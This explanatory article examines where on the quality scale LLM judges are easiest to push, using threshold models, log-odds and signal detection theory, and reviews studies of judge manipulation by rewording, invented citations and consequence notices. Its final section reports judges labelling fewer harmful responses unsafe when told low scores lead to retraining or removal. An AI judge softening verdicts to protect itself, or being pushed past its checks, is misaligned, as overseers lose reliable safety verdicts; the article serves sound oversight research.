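# Where on the Quality Scale LLM Judges Are Easiest to Push

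## How LLM judges reach a verdict and what can move it

An LLM judge is a large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) used to grade work, such as a school essay, a conference paper or the output of another language model. The judge receives the work with a written instruction, called the prompt, and returns a score, a label or a choice. The practice goes back to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, describes how judges now score benchmarks, sort content in live products and supply feedback for training new models.

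LLM judges' verdicts can change for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work, such as a reworded prompt or a fake citation. It is much less clear whether this happens mainly near a pass mark, at some particular level of quality, or equally across the quality scale.

### Three formats and a cut-off

In the scoring format, the judge sees one piece of work and gives it a number. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) lists the common ranges as 1–3, 1–5 and 1–10, with some judges scoring continuously from 0 to 1 or 0 to 100. One of its sample prompts has the judge rate news summaries from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on four dimensions. In the labelling format, the judge chooses between two permitted answers to a question, such as whether an article supports a given sentence, a reply is safe or an essay passes. In the comparison format, the judge sees two answers and picks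 the better one. Some versions allow a tie, and a few separate "both good" from "both bad".

A score becomes a decision only when someone sets a cut-off. Bloom, an open-source testing tool released at Anthropic (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), is an example from AI oversight. A judge reads the transcript of a conversation with the model under test and scores from 1 to 10 how strongly that model showed some unwanted behaviour, such as acting to preserve itself. In the published benchmarks, a transcript counts as showing the behaviour if it scores 7 or more, and the headline figure is the share of transcripts that do. Raising a transcript's score from 3 to 5 therefore does not change the headline figure, but raising it from 6 to 7 does.

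Labels and comparisons also have unwritten cut-offs. A judge's label changes from "safe" to "unsafe" once a reply contains enough evidence. In a comparison, an unbiased judge's cut-off is the point where the two answers are equally good.

The same scores can yield more or fewer wrong decisions depending on the pass mark. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-point checklists. Zhu had built the answers, so the correct verdict on every point was known. The judge's pass or fail was right for 96.1% of answers with a pass mark of four points and 90.0% with a pass mark of six. The answers contained about five and a half correct points on average, so a pass mark of six falls where the answers are concentrated.

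A cut-off can also hide changes in a judge's scores. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) asked judges to rate the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5 under two prompts that differed only in wording. Across the 19 judges consistent enough to interpret, rewording lowered agreement by 18.1 percentage points beyond the judges' ordinary inconsistency. When the researchers grouped the ratings into "4 or more" and "3 or less", the drop was 7.4 points, because much of the movement had been between neighbouring scores on the same side of the cut-off. They caution that a different cut-off would have removed a different share.

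### The basic terms on a scale from 1 to 5

Suppose a judge marks school essays from 1 to 5, an essay passes at 4, and three teachers have marked every essay separately.

A *push* is anything that moves the judge's verdict without changing the quality of the work. If an essay's score rises from 3 to 4 after someone adds an invented reference, the reference has pushed it. A push can also be unintentional, as when an essay's length affects its score. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, test many pushes in comparisons: swapping the order of the answers, padding one of them, attributing one to a famous model, asserting that most people prefer it, or mentioning the author's identity or that the author loves pasta.

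It is not always clear whether an edit only pushes the judge or also makes the answer worse. Lukassen and colleagues also rewrote the better of two answers in an emotional tone, such as anger or sadness. This cut the accuracy of a typical "typed decision model" (usually a language model fine-tuned to return probabilities instead of text) from 99% to 42%. But an angry answer to a maths question is arguably somewhat worse. Another of their tests breaks the reasoning in the better answer, which is not a push because the answer has become worse and the verdict should change.

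*Baseline quality* is how good the work is before any push, measured by something other than the judge under test, because the judge's own first score already contains its errors. Here it is the teachers' average, say 3. A *borderline item* has a baseline quality close to the cut-off, such as an essay the teachers put at 3.7. A *flip* is a change of verdict on the same piece of work, as when a score goes from 3 to 4 and a fail becomes a pass.

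A judge that gives 4 where the teachers give 3 shows *leniency*; one that gives 2 shows *severity*. Neither does much harm if the scores only serve to rank essays, since adding a point to every essay keeps the order. They matter once scores carry consequences of their own, such as passing or placement, as *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) points out. A standard model from educational testing, the many-facet Rasch model, makes severity exact. In the version that *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies to summaries, the chances of two neighbouring scores, c and c + 1, obey

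$$\log \frac{P(c+1)}{P(c)} = \theta - \rho - \delta - \tau_c$$

where θ is the quality of the summary, ρ the severity of the rater, δ the difficulty of scoring well on the dimension in question, and τ the difficulty of that particular step up the scale. The left-hand side is a log-odds, the logarithm of how much likelier the higher score is than the lower. Take a summary with θ = 1, a dimension with δ = 0 and a step from 3 to 4 with τ = 1. For a rater with severity 0 the log-odds are 0, so 3 and 4 are equally likely. For a rater with severity 1 they are −1, and of those two scores the 4 now comes up only 27% of the time.

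The formula gives each rater a single severity, which assumes that the rater is equally severe on work of every quality. A fitted severity therefore cannot by itself show whether a judge goes easier on weak work.

The word "severity" can also mislead when a high score is bad. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, use the model for hate speech, where higher scores mean more hateful. Their "severe" rater is slow to call a comment hateful, which most people would call lenient. They also found that when nine language models rated comments for dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the difficulties of successive steps on the scale followed no general order, so one point on a rating scale is not a fixed distance.

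*Score compression* means using a narrower range of scores than the work deserves. For example, a judge might give a 2 to an essay worth 1 and a 4 to an essay worth 5. The judge is lenient to the weak essay and severe to the strong one, but its average error is zero, so a single leniency figure would miss the problem. Coarse scoring, which means using few distinct values, can occur with or without compression. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge used only about 20 distinct values, and any two responses had a 67% chance of receiving the same score.

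*Calibration* can mean a property of a judge or a procedure applied to it. A judge is calibrated if its numbers match reality, for example if the essays it scores 4 average 4 with the teachers, or if the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Calibrating a judge means adjusting its numbers until they match, for example by converting every 4 to a 3 if the essays it scores 4 average 3 with the teachers.

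### Random variation and systematic shift

The same judge may give the same essay a 3 today and a 4 tomorrow. Setting the model's "temperature" to zero, which is meant to remove chance from its choice of words, does not fully prevent this. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times each at temperature zero on identical input. The main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, flipped about 5% of its head-to-head verdicts, and the rate ranged from 0.13% to 9.7% across judges. On items where the main judge's verdict changed at all, it flipped about 40% of the time. The noise is therefore concentrated in certain items, but the 40% figure does not show where they fall on the quality scale, because they were selected only by whether the verdict changed.

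Repeating a judgment can reduce the effect of random noise. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) found that, for two older and smaller judges, a majority vote over 11 runs matched the verdict of 50 runs with 95% probability on average. Voting does not correct a systematic shift, such as a judge being a point too lenient on every run.

To measure a push, researchers have to subtract the noise. Bellibatlu and colleagues showed each judge every item four times, twice under each wording of the prompt. On coherence, Claude Haiku agreed with itself 99.8% of the time when the prompt stayed the same and 79.2% of the time when the wording changed, so nearly all of its disagreement came from the wording. Lukassen and colleagues similarly compute an "excess" by taking the share of verdicts that change after the push and subtracting the share that change when they send the original again. They call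 it a bias only when the excess is clearly above 5 percentage points.

The subtraction can make a push look weaker when the judge's verdicts already vary between runs. If an essay passes on 30% of runs and a push raises this to 80%, a run before the push and a run after it will disagree 62% of the time. Two runs before the push already disagree 42% of the time, so the excess is 20 points. If a push instead takes an essay from never passing to passing on half of all runs, the excess is 50 points, although both pushes add 50 points to the chance of passing. Bellibatlu and colleagues saw the same effect between judges and declined to interpret results where a judge's repeated verdicts matched less than 90% of the time. If verdicts vary most on borderline work, counts of excess flips will tend to understate the effect of pushes there.

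### Four candidate answers

Suppose someone adds the same invented reference to every essay in the pile. Four patterns are possible.

- Pushes work best near the cut-off. The reference adds most of a point to an essay worth 3.7 and almost nothing to an essay worth 2. If the school lowers the pass mark from 4 to 3, the essays that are easy to push become those worth a little under 3.
- Pushes work best on ambiguous work, wherever the cut-off lies. An essay with a fine argument and terrible spelling might get 2, 4 and 5 from the three teachers. It is easy to push because there is a case for several scores, and it stays easy to push when the pass mark moves.
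- Pushes work best on weak work. Essays worth 1 or 2 gain more from the reference than essays worth 4, perhaps only because a score near the top of the scale has little room to rise.
- Pushes work equally everywhere and only look concentrated. The reference adds half a point to every essay, but only essays that were already within half a point of passing change their verdict. *Judged in Company* (2026), which treats a verdict as a hidden score passing a threshold, notes that flip rates then depend on how many items lie near that threshold.

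These explanations can be hard to tell apart. The number of flips will peak near the cut-off whether pushes are stronger there or equally strong everywhere, so studies also need to examine the underlying scores or probabilities. Separating the effect of closeness to the cut-off from that of ambiguity requires an experiment that moves the cut-off without changing the work. Testing a claim about weak work requires items across the whole range of quality, with an independent measure of how good each one is. Many studies lack one of these. *Jagged Judges*, for example, kept only items on which judges were likely to be uncertain, which is sensible in a stress test but leaves few clear cases for comparison. The answer may also differ between kinds of push.

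Much of the checking done by LLM judges happens before a model is released. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, includes an automated behavioural audit in its alignment assessment. Nobody can reread every transcript that such testing produces, so people who rely on judges for oversight have to choose which verdicts to recheck by hand. If pushes mostly flip verdicts near the cut-off, whether because they are stronger there or because only those verdicts can change, a reviewer with limited time should reread the transcripts that scored just below and just above it. On 40 hand-labelled transcripts, Gupta and colleagues' best judge agreed with humans most consistently in the lowest and highest score ranges. This gives some reason to trust the remaining verdicts, though it is better evidence for a score of 2 than for the difference between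 a 6 and a 7.

If ambiguity makes verdicts easier to push, the reviewer should look for transcripts on which several judges disagree, whatever scores they received. The worst case for oversight is that weak work is the easiest to push. A clearly unsafe output could then pass by a wide margin, and a reviewer who rechecked only the scores near the cut-off would never see it.

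## Why the same push flips most verdicts near a cut-off

A threshold model shows exactly how a push that acts with equal strength on every piece of work can still flip verdicts mostly near the cut-off. It treats the judge as forming an impression of each piece of work, equal to the work's quality q plus an error, and passing the work if the impression exceeds a cut-off h. If the errors follow a logistic curve (a bell shape with slightly heavier tails than the normal curve), the chance of a pass is

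$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(q-h)/s}}$$

where s is the typical size of the errors. The log-odds of a pass are then (q − h)/s, the distance from the cut-off in units of error.

In the school essay example, where the pass mark is 4, suppose s is 0.3. An essay worth 3.7 then passes 27% of the time, and an essay worth 2 passes 0.1% of the time. An invented reference that raises every impression by 0.3 increases the first essay's pass rate to 50% and the second's to 0.3%.

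The errors in this model can be the same on every run. Ayyagari's most consistent judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, almost never changed a verdict between identical runs, so it repeats nearly all of its errors when it sees the same item again. For a judge like that, p is better read as the share of essays of a given quality that pass.

### The size of a push in log-odds

Write L for the log-odds, so that p = 1/(1 + e^(−L)). Differentiating gives dp/dL = p(1 − p), so a small push d, measured in log-odds, changes the chance of a pass by about

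$$\Delta p \approx d \cdot p(1-p)$$

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 50%, 0.09 when p is 10% or 90%, and about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%. The table gives exact results for a small and a large push towards failing.

| Chance of a pass before | After a push of −0.5 | After a push of −3 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 92.0% | 48.6% |
| 80% | 70.8% | 16.6% |
| 50% | 37.8% | 4.7% |
| 10% | 6.3% | 0.6% |

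The percentages in the middle column make the 50% items look four times as easy to push as the 95% items, although the push was identical. Finding out which items moved more therefore requires converting pass rates to log-odds, including those from experiments that tell a judge what its verdict will cause.

The right-hand column shows that the effect is concentrated near the cut-off only when the push is small. A push of −3 lowers the 95% items by about as many percentage points as the 50% items, and it lowers the 80% items most. In general, the most affected items start half a push away from the cut-off, on the side the push moves them from. Changing a judge's instructions can have an effect this large. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), replacing a strict safety policy with a lenient one flipped 34–78% of ambiguous items, depending on the judge, but also 30–68% of clear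 ones.

Some judges always return the more likely of two labels, so a push flips their verdict only if it moves the probability across 50%. That takes a push of 0.41 in log-odds if the probability starts at 60%, and 2.2 if it starts at 90%. The typed decision models that Lukassen and colleagues tested work this way. Across all but two of their tests, irrelevant cues flipped 30% of the verdicts given with less than 60% confidence and 3% of those given with more than 90%. The odds of a flip roughly halved with each additional 10 percentage points of confidence.

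This pattern fits the threshold model's prediction, with two qualifications. First, the judge's own confidence measures distance from its cut-off and does not directly measure the quality of the answers. Second, a small push of equal strength on every item could not have flipped any verdict given with 90% confidence, so the pushes must have been much stronger on some items than on others. Even confident verdicts flipped in the two tests left out of the pooled figures, in which the better answer had an emotional tone or an invented citation.

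### How many items lie near the cut-off

The number of flips depends on how many items there are as well as on each item's chance of flipping. If each item has its own chance p of passing, a small push d changes the expected number of passes by about d times the sum of p(1 − p) over all the items. Suppose a judge screens 1,000 transcripts, of which 100 have a 50% chance of passing and 900 have a 10% chance. A push of −0.5 removes about 12 passes from the first group and 33 from the second. Each borderline transcript is more than three times as likely to lose its pass, but the second group loses more passes in total because it is nine times as large.

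If quality varies smoothly, the change in the number of passes is roughly the number of items per quality point at the cut-off times the size of the push in points. For example, if 1,000 essays are spread evenly over a 100-point scale, there are 10 per point, so a 2-point push changes the number of passes by about 20. This total doesn't depend on how noisy the judge is, as long as the cut-off isn't close to either end of the scale. With a very precise judge, the 20 essays are those within 2 points of the pass mark, where a reviewer could find them easily, while with a noisy judge they are scattered over a much wider range.

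Zhu's checklist experiment gives a rough check. The judge scored answers 0.46 points too high on average, and the correct scores had a mean of about five and a half and a standard deviation of 2.21. If the correct scores followed a bell curve and the judge added 0.46 to every one, it would wrongly pass or fail about 6%, 8%, 8% and 7% of answers at pass marks of four, five, six and seven points. The real error rates were 4%, 7%, 10% and 8%. So most of the variation between pass marks can be explained without assuming a special weakness near any of them, although the judge did somewhat worse in the crowded middle than this calculation predicts.

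Random disturbances follow a similar rule, which *Judged in Company* tests more stringently. Xie and Alanwar had five small open-weight models grade the same 2,000 items in random batches of 25 per prompt, so each item appeared with different neighbours each time. If an item passes with probability p across batches, its verdicts in two batches differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is again highest when p is 50%. A disturbance of typical size σ mainly flips items within about σ of the cut-off, so flips grow in proportion to σ, the square root of the variance. With the cut-off at the median item, a disturbance accounting for 1% of the variance in the hidden scores flips 4.5% of decisions, and one accounting for 10% flips 14.4%.

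This is why a judge can look stable by the usual measures and still change many decisions. On the two harder tasks, harmful comments and short science answers, new batches changed 11–22% of decisions. Yet the chance that a model ranked a randomly chosen positive item above a negative one changed by at most 3.3 percentage points between grading items alone and grading them in batches. Xie and Alanwar fitted the threshold model to pairs of batches, then used it to predict what share of items would receive mixed verdicts over six batches. The true shares ranged from 24.5% to 49.9%, and the predictions were off by 0.4 percentage points on average.

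### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, separates a judge's ability from its readiness to object. Suppose the judge must reject bad work. Let H be the share of bad work it rejects (hits) and FA the share of good work it rejects (false alarms). Then sensitivity d′ and criterion c are

$$d' = z(H) - z(FA), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(FA)\right]$$

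where z converts a proportion into the matching point on a normal curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity measures how far apart good and bad work look to the judge. The criterion is lower for a judge that needs less evidence before it rejects.

A judge that rejects 84% of bad work and 16% of good work has d′ = 2 and c = 0. If a push lowers its threshold for rejecting work by half a unit, it rejects 93% of bad work and 31% of good work. Its c is then −0.5 and its d′ is still 2, but its accuracy on an equal mix of good and bad work falls from 84% to 81%. Someone who saw only the accuracy might conclude that the judge had become worse at telling good work from bad.

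In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found this kind of change in LLMs that check other models' work. Five judges reviewed restaurant recommendations that either met all of a user's requirements or broke exactly one. When a recommendation broke a requirement, the judges could always see a customer review that revealed it. The researchers varied only the assistant's account of how it had checked its answer. When the reviews weren't labelled by restaurant, moving from no account to the most elaborate one raised the false-alarm rate from 39% to 60% and lowered accuracy from 80% to 70%. The criterion moved from −0.94 to −1.58, while d′ stayed between about 2.3 and 2.7. The effect differed greatly between judges. One Qwen model went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to 96%, while two Claude Opus models moved by 8 and 11 points.

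A uniform push would leave d′ constant, but the constant d′ here is weak evidence of a uniform push. The judges caught nearly every error throughout, so the estimate of d′ depends on about four missed errors at the start and none at the end.

### Compression lowers the bar and magnifies a push

So far the judge's impression has risen one point for each point of quality. With score compression it rises by less:

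$$\text{judge score} = a + b \times \text{quality}, \qquad b < 1$$

On a 100-point scale with a = 35 and b = 0.5, work worth 0 scores 35, work worth 70 scores 70, and work worth 100 scores 85. The judge scores work worth less than 70 too high and work worth more than 70 too low.

If a school sets the pass mark at 60 on this judge's scale, it passes work with a true quality of 50, since 35 + 0.5 × 50 = 60. In general, a pass mark P on the judge's scale corresponds to a true quality of (P − a)/b. The resulting bar can be too low or too high, depending on the pass mark. A pass mark of 80 requires a true quality of 90, and everyone fails if the pass mark is above 85.

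Suppose a push adds 2 points to the judge's scores. An essay can now pass with 58 points before the push, so the true quality required falls by 2/b, or 4 points, from 50 to 46. With ten essays per quality point, the push changes about 40 verdicts instead of 20. Random errors in the judge's scores are also multiplied by 1/b when converted to quality.

This magnification assumes that the push adds its 2 points after the compression. A push might instead act on the judge's impression before the scores are compressed. In that case, a change equivalent to 4 quality points would show up as 2 points on the judge's scale, so compression would hide some of the push's strength without adding to it. In either case, 2 points on a compressed scale matter more than 2 points on an uncompressed one, but a judge with less compression would be safer only if the push acts after compression.

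LLM scores are compressed into a narrower range than human scores. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026), essays that people scored 6 and 1 received average LLM scores of 4.00 and 2.15. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026), machine marks had only 46–83% of the spread of human marks.

A straight line only approximates the relationship between the judge's scores and the reference scores, and studies differ in which score they predict from the other. Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, predicts the reference score from the judge's score, which is the direction needed for a correction. For the noise-free judge above, that line has a slope of 2 instead of 0.5. Morandi's simulated judge also had a bend in its scores, and even the best straight-line correction left errors of up to about 0.18 on a 1-to-5 scale.

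### Floors, ceilings and coarse labels

Scores can't go above or below the ends of the scale, so if an invented reference normally adds half a point, an essay that would otherwise score 4.8 out of 5 can gain only 0.2. Upward pushes will therefore seem to work best on weak essays, and downward pushes on strong ones. Testing both directions separates the effect of this limit from a real vulnerability in weak essays, because essays that are truly easier to push should move more in either direction.

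Checklist scores also have a ceiling, because a judge can give undeserved credit only for points that are missing. Zhu's judge wrongly credited 10.4% of missing points and almost never denied credit for a point that was present. On a ten-point checklist, an answer with two points present therefore gains 0.83 points on average, while an answer with eight gains 0.21. The expected score is 1.04 + 0.896 × quality, where quality is the number of points present, so the scale is mildly compressed. Because the error is equally likely on every missing point, the larger gains of weak answers do not show that the judge checks them less carefully.

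A given shift in log-odds also changes a probability less near 0% or 100% than near 50%. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the shift that raised false alarms from 39% to 60% would have raised the detection of errors from 98.6% to only 99.4%, a difference of about two judgments out of 285. The experiment therefore could not show whether elaborate accounts made judges more suspicious of all recommendations or only of the correct ones.

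A yes/no label hides even more, because it doesn't show any movement that stays on one side of the cut-off. Under four of the cues that Lukassen and colleagues tested, a typical model's probability moved by more than 10 points without changing the verdict on 19–24% of comparisons, about as often as the verdict flipped. These movements are harmless if only the verdict matters, but not if the probability itself is used as a score, such as a reward for training another model.

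*Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (Cole, 2026) shows that adding a third grade, such as "partly met", can reveal score changes that pass/fail labels hide. Stretching all scores away from the pass mark, or squeezing them towards it, leaves every pass and fail unchanged but can move some scores across a second boundary. In 14 constructed examples based on a judge of maths and science answers, the stretch changed the three-grade labels every time but never the pass/fail labels.

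Adding more grades to the scale does not fully solve the problem. If a push raises each criterion in the same proportion as a real improvement would, the scores look like those of better work however fine the scale is. Cole constructed two cases that had identical tables of grades but differed by 18 percentage points in implied accuracy, though searches among naturally occurring changes found no exact match of this kind.

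A finer scale also gives the judge more verdicts to change between. In *Judged in Company*, new batches changed the star rating of 16–21% of reviews but only 2.9–3.9% of decisions about whether a review deserved at least four stars. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that rewording the prompt changed 1–5 ratings more than yes/no answers or choices between two texts. But the ratings remained the least stable even after the researchers reduced them to two groups, so the number of available scores cannot fully explain the difference.

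### How uniform are real pushes?

So far we have mostly assumed that a push adds the same amount to the log-odds of every item. Laubrock (2026) tested this most directly in *Represented but misread*. Laubrock asked six open-weight models whether a person or an AI had written each of a set of German texts, and measured the log-odds of the two answers from the models' next-word probabilities. The push was a sentence added to the prompt stating that either 20% or 80% of the texts were AI-generated.

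If the judge believes the sentence, and the sentence changes nothing else, the log-odds for every text should rise by the same amount:

$$\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} - \ln\frac{0.2}{0.8} = \ln 16 \approx 2.77$$

Base models, which have learned to continue text but have not yet been trained as chatbots, moved much less, with average shifts of 0.18 to 1.40. The shifts varied little from text to text, with standard deviations of 0.08 to 0.33.

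Sensitivity (d′) changed little, moving by 0.14 on average across all the base and post-trained models, in no consistent direction. In 24 of the 72 comparisons, the criterion could not move measurably because the model gave almost every text the same answer, whichever share the prompt stated. In the 14 comparisons where neither condition was close to such a limit, the criterion shifted reliably in all 14 and d′ in three.

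These results support the uniform model less strongly than they first appear to. The base models' log-odds had a standard deviation of only 0.21 to 0.53 among texts of the same kind, so an unevenness of 0.33 is not negligible. Many of the models also had a sensitivity close to zero, so the push could do little to reduce it. And a base rate, unlike an invented reference, is legitimate information that a good judge should use.

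The assumption of a uniform shift fits post-trained models less well, and these are the models people use as judges. Five of the six shifted by 3.67 to 10.93, far more than the benchmark, and the standard deviation of the shift across texts was as high as 3.14. Some of this reflects a general tendency towards extreme log-odds after post-training. Wording also mattered, since naming the human share first cut the shift in one Gemma model from 10.65 to 5.61. When shifts are this large and uneven, being far from the cut-off no longer does much to stop a verdict from flipping. But Laubrock's task was detecting AI authorship, which has no scale of quality, so the figures may not carry over to grading.

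Cacioli (2026) also found the simple model incomplete. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* reports a test of whether raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, would shift the criterion without changing sensitivity. Both changed in 168,000 trials of factual question answering by three models. The result is hard to interpret because temperature changes the answers as well as the confidence in them.

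Cacioli also found, more importantly for judges, that the models' confidence varied more for correct answers than for wrong ones. The formula for d′ above assumes equal spread, and when the spread is unequal, moving only the criterion can change the computed d′. For example, suppose the noise has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the signal has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.67. Moving the criterion from 1 to 0 lowers the computed d′ from 1.6 to 1.2, although the judge separates the two kinds of item just as well as before. Small changes in d′ are therefore poor evidence that a push has damaged a judge's ability.

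In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined what happens far from the cut-off by asking 44 open models questions such as whether using a humidifier is wise in a very dry room. They used a rule to score how much each action would help, from −3 to +3. Under the threshold model, the share of "yes" answers should climb smoothly with this score. Instead, the share jumped between −1 and 0 and was flat on either side. No model answered "yes" reliably more often at +3 than at +1, and for the median model the share stayed near one half even for helpful actions.

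So a case that is clear by the researchers' rule could be borderline for the model, which would make p(1 − p) large well away from the true cut-off. The questions conveyed the size of a problem only through words such as "slightly" and "dangerously", which may explain part of the flatness. They also concerned whether to act, not how good a piece of work is. Dong and colleagues did shift the criterion without a significant change in sensitivity, by training models to imitate copies of themselves with altered internal activations.

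*Judged in Company* again provides the closest test for grading itself, because its data allow the cut-off to move while the work stays the same. If new neighbours disturbed the hidden scores equally at every level, the estimated share of variance due to the batch should not depend on the cut-off. That share differed between cut-offs by a factor of 1.4 to 2.8 for harmful comments and 3.2 to 5.2 for star ratings. A threshold model that predicts flips well at one cut-off can therefore still mispredict how many occur at another.

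## Telling the judge what its verdict will cause

An LLM judge's prompt may mention what its verdict will lead to, for example that a model with low safety scores will be retrained. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026, not the Bloom team) tested whether such a notice shifts the verdict when the judged text is identical. They concluded that it makes judges more lenient, especially on ambiguous responses. They also published the share of "unsafe" labels for each kind of response, so we can use the threshold model to test that conclusion.

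The experiment used 1,520 fixed responses to questions from three benchmarks: HarmBench (requests for harmful help), WildGuard (adversarial prompts from real use) and MT-Bench (ordinary questions). The responses came in four equal tiers:

- Correct responses, which Qwen2.5-72B wrote under instructions to be helpful and stay within policy.
- Subtly harmful or misleading responses, mostly from Llama 3.3 70B under adversarial prompting. One describes which household chemicals react dangerously but leaves out the safety advice that the correct version gives.
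- Stock refusals from GPT-4o-mini.
- Overtly harmful responses from existing datasets.

The judges were three open-weight models, Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Each labelled every response "safe" or "unsafe" under four system prompts, for a total of 18,240 judgments. The baseline prompt was "You are a helpful AI assistant." The other three each added a notice that models with consistently low scores would be retrained, that such models would be permanently removed from service, or that models with consistently high scores would be deployed to millions of users. Gupta and colleagues expected the two threats to make judges lenient and the promise of deployment to make them strict.

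### Results on HarmBench

The table shows the percentage of HarmBench responses that each judge labelled unsafe.

| Judge | Tier | Baseline | Retraining | Removal | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Correct | 10.0 | 7.3 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| | Subtly harmful | 38.7 | 32.7 | 33.3 | 34.7 |
| | Overtly harmful | 96.0 | 94.7 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Correct | 9.4 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 8.1 |
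| | Subtly harmful | 33.1 | 26.0 | 30.8 | 23.3 |
| | Overtly harmful | 73.5 | 69.8 | 73.1 | 74.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Correct | 14.0 | 12.0 | 13.3 | 15.4 |
| | Subtly harmful | 38.7 | 32.7 | 33.3 | 31.3 |
| | Overtly harmful | 86.7 | 82.0 | 89.3 | 81.3 |

Under the deployment notice, DeepSeek-R1 labelled 23.3% of subtly harmful responses "unsafe", down from 33.1%, the largest fall for any judge. Across all judges and notices, the share labelled "unsafe" fell by an average of 5.9 percentage points for subtly harmful responses, 2.0 for correct ones and 2.2 for overtly harmful ones. The share for refusals could hardly fall, because the judges labelled at most 1.3% of them "unsafe" to begin with.

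Gupta and colleagues explain that judges are least confident about ambiguous responses, so context can change their verdicts on those. They did not measure confidence because they had no access to the judges' probabilities.

### The same results in log-odds

Under the threshold model, a push of equal strength at every point on the quality scale would produce much the same pattern. Gupta and colleagues do not report log-odds, so the figures here are converted from their percentages. Negative numbers mean greater leniency.

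DeepSeek-R1's record fall, from 33.1% to 23.3%, is a shift of −0.49 in log-odds. Its fall on correct responses under the retraining notice, from 9.4% to 6.0%, is only about a third as large in percentage points but almost the same in log-odds, at −0.48. For Qwen, the order of the tiers reverses, with the removal notice shifting its verdicts by −0.23 on subtly harmful responses and by −0.74 on overtly harmful ones.

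The next table shows each judge's average change across the three notices in percentage points, with the shift in log-odds in brackets.

| Judge | Correct | Subtly harmful | Overtly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | −2.7 (−0.34) | −5.1 (−0.22) | −3.1 (−0.59) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −2.9 (−0.41) | −6.4 (−0.31) | −1.2 (−0.06) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.4 (−0.04) | −6.2 (−0.27) | −2.4 (−0.17) |
| Average | −2.0 (−0.26) | −5.9 (−0.27) | −2.2 (−0.27) |

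On average, the effect is no longer concentrated on ambiguous work. Shifting every rate in the baseline column by −0.27 would have reduced "unsafe" labels by 2.4 points on correct responses, 6.0 on subtly harmful ones and 3.4 on overtly harmful ones, which is close to the observed drops.

The near-perfect match between the three averages is partly luck, since the individual judges disagree. Qwen moved most on overtly harmful responses and DeepSeek-V3 on subtly harmful ones. DeepSeek-R1's results give some support to Gupta and colleagues' idea that ambiguous work is the most susceptible. At baseline, the model labelled only 73.5% of overtly harmful responses unsafe, so a uniform push should have moved that tier almost as many points as the subtly harmful one, but the overtly harmful tier barely moved. However, DeepSeek-R1's largest average shift in log-odds was on correct responses, which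 doesn't fit the idea.

Some of these figures rest on very few verdicts. Qwen's shift of −0.74 is a drop from 144 "unsafe" labels to 138, out of 150. If three of those six labels hadn't changed, the shift would have been −0.43. DeepSeek-R1's shift of −0.48 on correct responses is a drop from 14 labels to 9, while its record fall on subtly harmful responses involves about 15. Even if no verdict moved the other way, six changes in the same direction would happen by chance about 3% of the time, and five about 6%. These examples are also among the largest shifts in the table. So the log-odds can't show that clear cases are easier to push than ambiguous ones, only that the evidence for the opposite is weak.

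Converting a whole tier's rate to log-odds could also hide a real weakness on ambiguous work. Suppose a judge labels each response in half of a tier unsafe 5% of the time and each response in the other half 75% of the time, for an overall rate of 40%. A push of −0.5 on every response lowers the overall rate to 33.8%, which looks like a shift of only −0.27. The more mixed a tier is, the more its overall rate understates the push. If the subtly harmful tier is the most mixed, the push on its individual responses may have been stronger than in the other tiers. Settling this would take several runs per response, or the judges' probabilities.

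Tiers with similar overall rates can differ greatly in how much the judge's prompt affects them. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge responses to HarmBench requests under 12 differently written prompts. The "harmful" rate averaged 17.5% for copyright requests and 15.0% for cybercrime, but it varied between prompts by 39.6 percentage points for copyright and only 3.5 for cybercrime. Zhang suggests that people can reasonably disagree about whether, say, paraphrasing a protected text is harmful. Most of the cybercrime responses may have been clearly harmful or clearly harmless, with few near the cut-off.

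### A change of criterion, and whether it is an error

The retraining notice changed the judges' criterion more than their sensitivity. If overtly harmful responses count as bad work and correct ones as good work, the notice raised the criterion on HarmBench by about 0.15 for Qwen and DeepSeek-V3 and 0.17 for DeepSeek-R1. Sensitivity (d′) rose for two judges and fell for the third, with no change larger than 0.13.

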